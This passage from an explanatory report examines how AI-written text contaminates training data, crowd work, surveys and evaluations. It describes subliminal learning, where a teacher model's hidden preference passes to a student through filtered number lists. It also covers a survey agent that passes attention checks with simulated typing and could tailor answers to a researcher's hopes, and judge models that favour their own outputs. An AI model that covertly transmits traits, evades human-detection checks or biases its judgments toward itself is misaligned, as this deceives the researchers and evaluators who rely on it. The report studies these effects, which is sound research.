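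Some of the proposed remedies also depend on labels. Dohmatob and colleagues calculated the best weight to give synthetic data in their regression setting. That weight is close to zero when real data are plentiful, but a developer can apply it only if they know which examples are synthetic. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, a 2025 study, uses a detector in place of labels. The test was a closed loop in which models continued human-written passages, a much more controlled setting than a web archive.

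Experiments that train models on real web text of uncertain authorship seem to be very rare or nonexistent. In the studies above, and in the small SynthSentry trial by Myakala and colleagues, researchers made the synthetic text themselves. A more direct experiment would train two models on web pages from 2026. One training set would leave out the pages that a detector flags as AI-written, and the other would leave out an equal number of unflagged pages on the same subjects. The detector's mistakes would still blur the comparison.

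Models have generally improved while the amount of AI text on the web has grown. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but developers also used more computing power, better filters and new training methods. The models might have improved faster on cleaner data.

### Style, errors and names

Visokay and colleagues expect earlier models to increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones. If a quarter of a training set is AI-written, a word that models use 20 times as often as people do will appear in the set 5.75 times as often as in human writing. A model that faithfully imitates the whole training set will use the word that often too.

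Developers later train models to give answers that people rate highly, which changes the models' style again. So if two chatbots both overuse "crucial", they may have learned it from each other's text or from similar ratings, and the overuse alone isn't enough to tell which.

Factual errors can pass from one model to another because a model learns to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. A wrong date in one article will probably have little effect if hundreds of other pages give the right one. The risk is greater when a popular chatbot gives thousands of people the same wrong answer and many of them publish it.

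There is little direct evidence of how often models pick up errors from unlabelled AI text on the web. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained partly on synthetic text, acknowledged a possible weakness in factual grounding. Myakala and colleagues cite research in which models trained repeatedly on AI text remained fluent after their factual accuracy began to fall. Neither example concerns errors that developers unknowingly collected from the web.

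A model can also learn the wrong name for itself. After pretraining, it has no special knowledge of who developed it, so it completes a sentence such as "I am an AI model made by" with whatever is likely given its training text. If that text contains many published conversations with ChatGPT, the most likely answer may be "OpenAI". Developers can correct this with further training or a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The default prompt for Alibaba's Qwen, for example, includes the model's name and its developer, Alibaba Cloud. If a chatbot gives a rival's name, that is weak evidence that its developer deliberately copied the rival, because training on ordinary web pages could have the same effect.

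### Hidden preferences in lists of numbers

AI text can also transmit a trait that no reader could find in it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. The researchers tell a model, the "teacher", that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

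Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction about cats shifts the teacher's internal numerical values in a particular direction. This makes "cat" a more likely answer and slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. During fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce those numbers by shifting its own internal values in nearly the same direction, so it also picks up the preference for cats.

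The researchers tested this by removing the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, and almost none of the preference passed to the student. They also added the student's shift to an untrained copy of the model, which then began to show the preference.

This account also explains why teacher and student usually have to share a base model, the model they both start from. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, so the shift that produces one model's numbers may not represent the same idea in another. There may be exceptions, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training text covered a broad range of subjects.

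The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student named wolves in 50 percent of its answers with the prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent with no prompt. Before training, the figure was 9 percent.

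Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, but that may be too strong. Hu and colleagues produced it by training only the table that converts tokens into numbers, even in models that had shown no effect under the usual method. Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether LoRA was involved.

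The effect also occurs when the training text isn't a list of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (October 2026) reports it in eight new kinds of task. In one of them, summarising text, a preference for whales passed to the student model almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

A model trained from scratch on the web is unlikely to pick up traits this way. It doesn't share a starting point with the models whose text it is trained on, and that text comes from many models following different instructions. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes an existing model on posts that the same model may have written. Without labels, the developer might not know this was happening.

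Hu and colleagues describe a possible check for such datasets, which searches for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the text. Given lists of numbers from teacher models with a favourite animal, it recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked when they mixed the numbers with unrelated text, as long as the mixture still changed the student model's behaviour.

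## What happens to evaluations that assume a human author?

When a detector's test set includes AI-written texts mislabeled as human, correctly flagging them counts as a false positive. Suppose a model wrote 1,000 of 10,000 supposedly human texts, and the detector catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of human text. It flags 900 of the AI texts and nine of the human ones. The researcher, who believes that people wrote all 10,000, reports a false positive rate of 9.1 percent, about 90 times the true rate.

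```
measured false positive rate = c × s + (1 - c) × f
```

This is the earlier formula for the flagged share, where c is the share of hidden AI text, s is sensitivity and f is the true false positive rate. Even when c is 1 percent, this detector's measured rate is 1 percent, ten times the true one. A worse detector can also look better. One that catches only half of AI text would have a measured rate of 5.1 percent on the original test set, so someone comparing measured false positive rates would choose it.

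The damage is greater when a developer uses such a set of supposedly human texts to choose the detector's cut-off. If a tenth of the texts are secretly AI-written and the developer sets the cut-off to flag only 1 percent of the set, the detector can flag at most a tenth of the hidden AI texts. If those texts are typical of AI writing, the finished detector will miss at least 90 percent of it. Karr and colleagues avoided one form of this mistake. Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and they did not count those flags as errors because some of the authors may have used AI.

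Mistakes in preparing data can also produce wrong labels. DetectRL is a popular English collection for testing detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found that 336 of the 1,008 "human" records in one of its test sets contained machine text, as did 10,847 of the 32,574 in the matching training set. The detector in the example above would have a measured false positive rate of 30 percent on that test set. Shill and Nandi could trace the error by comparing the records with the original files, which had the right labels, but nobody can make that comparison for text that a person submitted as their own.

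### Chatbot phrases in the AI samples

DetectRL's AI samples have a different fault. Its builders asked four models to write abstracts, news articles, stories and reviews, and kept many of the replies whole, including openings such as "Sure! Here is". Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, found refusals or phrases like this in 98.5 percent of the samples from Claude-instant, an early Anthropic model. In one set of creative writing tasks, Google's PaLM refused 396 of 700 requests, and DetectRL included the refusals as samples of AI writing.

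Dingfelder and Riess trained a classifier on the Claude samples that was 99.9 percent accurate on ordinary test texts. They then put "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title" in front of 560 human texts, and the classifier recognised only 68 (12.1 percent) as human. After they removed the phrases from the training data, a new classifier recognised 544 (97.1 percent).

Relying on phrases such as "Here is" can make a detector look more accurate than it is, because people usually delete them before they publish. The researchers found little sign of this when they tested a classifier on other kinds of text and other models. It did equally well whether or not the test texts still contained the phrases, so it must have learned other patterns too. The clearest harm is to people whose own articles begin with "Here is", because a detector may mistake their writing for AI text.

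### Paid workers who use a model

Much of the data that researchers treat as human comes from people paid to do small online tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first estimate of how many of these workers use a language model. They had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, a task repeated from an earlier study, and examined the workers' keystrokes and summaries. They concluded that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a model.

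A follow-up a few weeks later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at 33 to 35 percent among 168 workers on Prolific. Its classifier labelled as AI-written 55 percent of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9 percent of summaries by those who had not. This supports the estimate, because copying the abstract is the obvious way to give it to a chatbot.

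Chatbots are also especially useful for summarising. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured AI use across all kinds of tasks. They collected chat histories and work records donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, then looked for conversations that took place during a task and helped to answer it. Of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026, 1 percent involved such help, with no detectable rise over time. About 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for a task at least once, but 5 percent of them made 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

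The true share may be higher, because three-quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers could not see those conversations. It could also be lower, because the sample left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. The result is still good evidence that a third is far too high for Prolific as a whole, though it may be right for tasks that mostly involve writing.

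Workers risked little by using AI, because researchers approved 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 where the visible instructions prohibited AI use.

### Human baselines and reference answers

Researchers often give a model and people the same test to judge whether the model outperforms them. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved knowledge or reasoning, which such tests measure. Suppose that unaided people average 60 percent on a test, a model scores 90, and one participant in ten gives the questions to that model. The human average then rises to 63, and the model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 27. If a third of the participants cheat, the average is 70 and the lead is 20. If 1 percent cheat, the lead shrinks by only 0.3 points.

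When people in the human comparison group use the model, their average score moves toward the model's, so people and models look more alike than they are. A model that does worse than people then looks better than it should. If the model does better, its lead looks too small. King and Worthington found that AI peer reviews outscored those of paid experts, and the true gap could be larger if some of the experts also used AI.

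Undisclosed AI text causes a different error when a person's answer serves as the standard. Researchers have long scored summaries and translations by how closely they match a reference written by a person. Suppose a model's summaries score 0.40 against human references and 0.55 against AI-written ones. If a third of the references are secretly AI-written, the model scores 0.45. This raises the scores of models that write like the one the workers used, and puts models that write more like a person at a disadvantage.

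### Surveys answered by models

A program can also answer a survey in place of a person. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one around OpenAI's o4-mini. The program reads each question and passes it to the model, along with its previous answers and an invented age, income, education and home state. It then enters the reply with simulated mouse movements, typing and typos. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. In one question, people were supposed to type 17 and language models were supposed to type the first five digits of pi. The program typed 17 every time.

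Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than operating on a real platform, where a program would also need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid checks for coordinated activity. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so others cannot verify the results. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply. Their objection about platforms is still reasonable. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* illustrates the difference with a survey that had no accounts to check and spread through social media and professional groups. It collected 32 responses in three weeks, then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

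Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out how common AI agents are among survey respondents on paid platforms. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, they first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some of the tests were useless because more than 16 percent of these people failed them. The researchers kept five, including an analysis of typing, instructions in transparent text that only a program would read, and questions that models can answer but most people can't. Only 2.4 percent of the people failed at least one of the five, while every commercial AI agent with simple instructions failed at least one.

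On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Some of them were probably people who looked up an answer or pasted text, which nobody in the supervised group was likely to do. An audit that Sehgal and colleagues cite found that fully automatic agents made up no more than 1 percent of respondents on most platforms. Two of its authors are Prolific employees, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

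In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for people who had a chatbot write their answers to a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged respondents who copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. The table compares the flagged respondents' results with those of the other respondents.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
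|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Workers who used a model to summarise | Not tested | 33–46% |
| *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* | Summaries written with a model | 33–35% | Not tested |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents flagged for pasting or admitting AI use | 8% | 83.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Respondents who failed any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
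| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions of all kinds with help from ChatGPT | 1% | Not tested |

Xu and Malkin tested only about 50 people on each platform for this comparison, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Mechanical Turk also had problems with careless and fraudulent answers long before ChatGPT.

### How AI answers change a survey's results

Xu and Malkin's survey included a question about handling drone data. The answers flagged as AI-written were longer than the others (a median of 31 words against 12), covered more themes (four against one) and were more similar to one another in meaning. Eleven percent of the flagged respondents wanted their data deleted, compared with about 30 percent of the others. But I calculate from the survey's percentages that 41 of the 46 flagged respondents came from Mechanical Turk, while most of the others came from Prolific, so some of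 these differences may be between the two platforms' users rather than between people and models.

AI answers can hide a real effect or create a false one. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10 percent of responses reduced the measured effect of a treatment from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as expected if the treatment had no effect on the AI answers, since 90 percent of 0.40 is 0.36. In another projection, a contamination rate of 4.4 percent inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. If the AI answers were simply mixed in with the human ones, the two groups would have to differ by about 52 points to produce that change. Westwood's program could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly, which would create an effect that no human respondent had shown.

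Deleting suspicious responses can introduce a new error. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed an AI test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. They infer that AI answers had inflated the rating. But real people who use AI for surveys probably think it is acceptable, and removing them would make the public look more disapproving than it is.

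### Preference labels and model judges

Developers pay people to choose the better of two answers and use those choices in training. If a worker asks a chatbot to choose, the chatbot's choice is recorded as a human one. Developers also use models as judges because they cost less than people, and check them against human choices. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites an early test in which GPT-4's choices matched people's preferences more than 80 percent of the time.

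Hidden AI use would make a model judge look more reliable. Suppose a judge agrees with unaided people 75 percent of the time and with workers who copied a chatbot's choice 95 percent of the time. If a quarter of the workers did so, the measured agreement is 80 percent. (These figures are invented, and there is no sign that this happened in the GPT-4 test.)

Models used as judges also tend to rate their own answers above those of people or other models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* describes 2024 research which found that a model's ability to recognise its own output contributes to this bias. An employer who uses a model to rank résumés might therefore favour applicants who wrote theirs with the same model.

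A judge model's bias toward its own answers is easy to overestimate, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's score for its own answers with a separate "gold" judgement of their quality. If a judge gives its own answers 8 out of 10 and a rival's answers 7, the gap is one point. If the gold score for the judge's own answers is 7.5, the bias is only half a point. This correction depends on accurate gold scores, which would need to come from people who did not consult a similar model.

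Using a different model as judge may not be enough to avoid bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measures bias towards models of the same family, such as two from one developer, and cites research in which judges favoured models that behave like them. When such a judge compares AI answers with human ones, the bias favours the AI answers. But if some of the "human" answers are AI-written, they benefit from it too, so the test will understate the bias.

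### Who wrote it, and how language is changing

Authorship attribution means identifying a writer by style. An investigator compares a disputed text with writing samples from each suspect, looking at habits such as sentence length and the use of common words. This method assumes that the samples show how each suspect writes, and that different people write differently.

In software development, for example, AI tools undermine both assumptions. Programmers propose changes to shared code in "pull requests", which include a written description. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a program to tell which of five AI coding agents had produced a pull request. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 overall and 0.84 when each agent counted equally. Nearly all of the evidence came from the descriptions and other messages rather than the code. The program still worked well after Ghaleb removed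 the agents' names and other explicit marks.

If thousands of developers let the same agent write their descriptions, those texts will carry the agent's style and little of the developers' own. An attribution program could then credit them all to one person. It could also credit a single developer's descriptions from before and after adopting the agent to two different people. Both errors should be less likely when people write their own drafts and use AI only to edit them, because Shan and colleagues found that AI editing leaves a much weaker common style than full generation.

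Ghaleb also found wrong labels in the collection used for the study, where 6,618 pull requests were labelled human based on the account that submitted them. A developer can use an agent without changing accounts, and at least 5 percent of these pull requests disclosed that an agent had helped. The real share is probably higher, because nobody can count the developers who used an agent and didn't mention it.

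In studies of language change, AI text can be mistaken for a change in human usage, as with wordfreq, and it can also hide real differences between groups. Suppose people in one region use a phrase 30 times per million words and people in another use it 10 times. If a fifth of the text from each region comes from a model that uses the phrase 20 times per million words, the measured rates become 28 and 12, and the gap shrinks from 20 to 16. Recordings of unscripted conversation avoid most of this problem, but they are harder to collect than web pages and miss changes that occur only in writing.

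### Old samples and supervised writing

Restricting human samples to old texts can mean discarding almost all of them. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test collection for detectors, started with 1,006,218 pairs of questions and answers from the website Zhihu and kept only the 25,833 posted before 2020, about 2.6 percent. Its human-written news articles date from 2005 to 2011. If a test compares articles that old with the output of recent models, a detector could do well by recognising the period instead of the author.

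*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) combines responses from three surveys, including one of PhD students, with simulated AI-assisted answers. Because the surveys predate 2020, the human labels are about as certain as they can be, but the simulated answers may differ from those of people who actually use a chatbot to complete a survey.

Old samples also show only a detector's false positives, not the AI text it misses. Isley and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their admissions essays.

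Researchers can label new text with certainty by watching people write it, but this is slow and expensive, and people may behave differently under supervision. Xu and Malkin tried it with 88 student volunteers, assigning some to use a language model and others to work without one. They had hoped to train a detector on the results, but found that the students behaved differently from people online, who often visited other websites during a survey.

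A test's builders can also create mixed texts themselves and record each change. For *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) removed sentences from English and Russian texts and had models fill the gaps, so they know exactly which characters the models wrote. They also deleted common refusal phrases and formatting that detectors could use as shortcuts. For a smaller set, they paid editors to rework AI texts by hand, which was expensive. The text around the inserted passages came from existing collections of human writing, so its human label is only as reliable as those collections.

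### Keystrokes, pasting and promises

Keystroke records cost less than supervision and can cover people working at home. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) used them to distinguish composing a text from copying one. People composing tend to type more slowly where the content is more complex. The correlation between complexity and the pause before each key was 0.35 to 0.55 for composition and below 0.15 for copying.

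In a test on 4,971 writers, a classifier using seven keystroke measurements correctly identified which of two texts was composed and which was copied about 83 percent of the time. That is useful for screening a large collection but not accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. A program like Westwood's can also imitate typing, although Zhang and colleagues' typing test caught all the agents whose designers didn't know which tests the survey contained. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests avoided detection, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

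Recording keystrokes also intrudes on privacy, since a full record includes sentences that the writer deleted. Condrey's method reduces this intrusion by storing only the timing of keystrokes. Pasting alone is a poor sign of AI use, because people also paste from their own notes. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45 percent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste something, compared with the 8 percent whom Xu and Malkin flagged with stricter rules.

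Some researchers block pasting. When Xu and Malkin did this on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent of responses were low quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open-ended question. Another 14 percent had no keystroke data, which suggests those respondents had disabled or altered the survey's tracking code. Blocking may have removed some AI text without replacing it with much useful human text.

Asking participants to be honest takes almost no effort. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid AI were flagged, compared with four of 50 who received no such request, but that difference could easily be chance. Answers to a direct question are even less reliable, because none of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, including the few whose pasting had revealed it. A signed promise may deter some people, but it can't guarantee that a text's authorship label is correct.

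### Testing several contamination rates

When nobody can be sure of the human labels, researchers can report what their result would be under several assumptions. For a detector, this means solving the formula from the beginning of this section for the true false positive rate:

```
f = (measured rate - c × s) / (1 - c)
```

With a measured rate of 9.1 percent, the results are:

| Assumed share of hidden AI text | True rate if sensitivity is 90% | True rate if sensitivity is 70% |
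|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The calculation is easy, but it replaces one figure with a range, and in this case the range is so wide that the detector could be either excellent or useless. It also requires an estimate of how well the detector catches the hidden AI texts, which can't be obtained from the test set. The measured rate does limit the share of "human" texts that can be AI-written. At a sensitivity of 90 percent, that share is at most about 10.1 percent, because a larger one would have produced more flags than the researcher saw.
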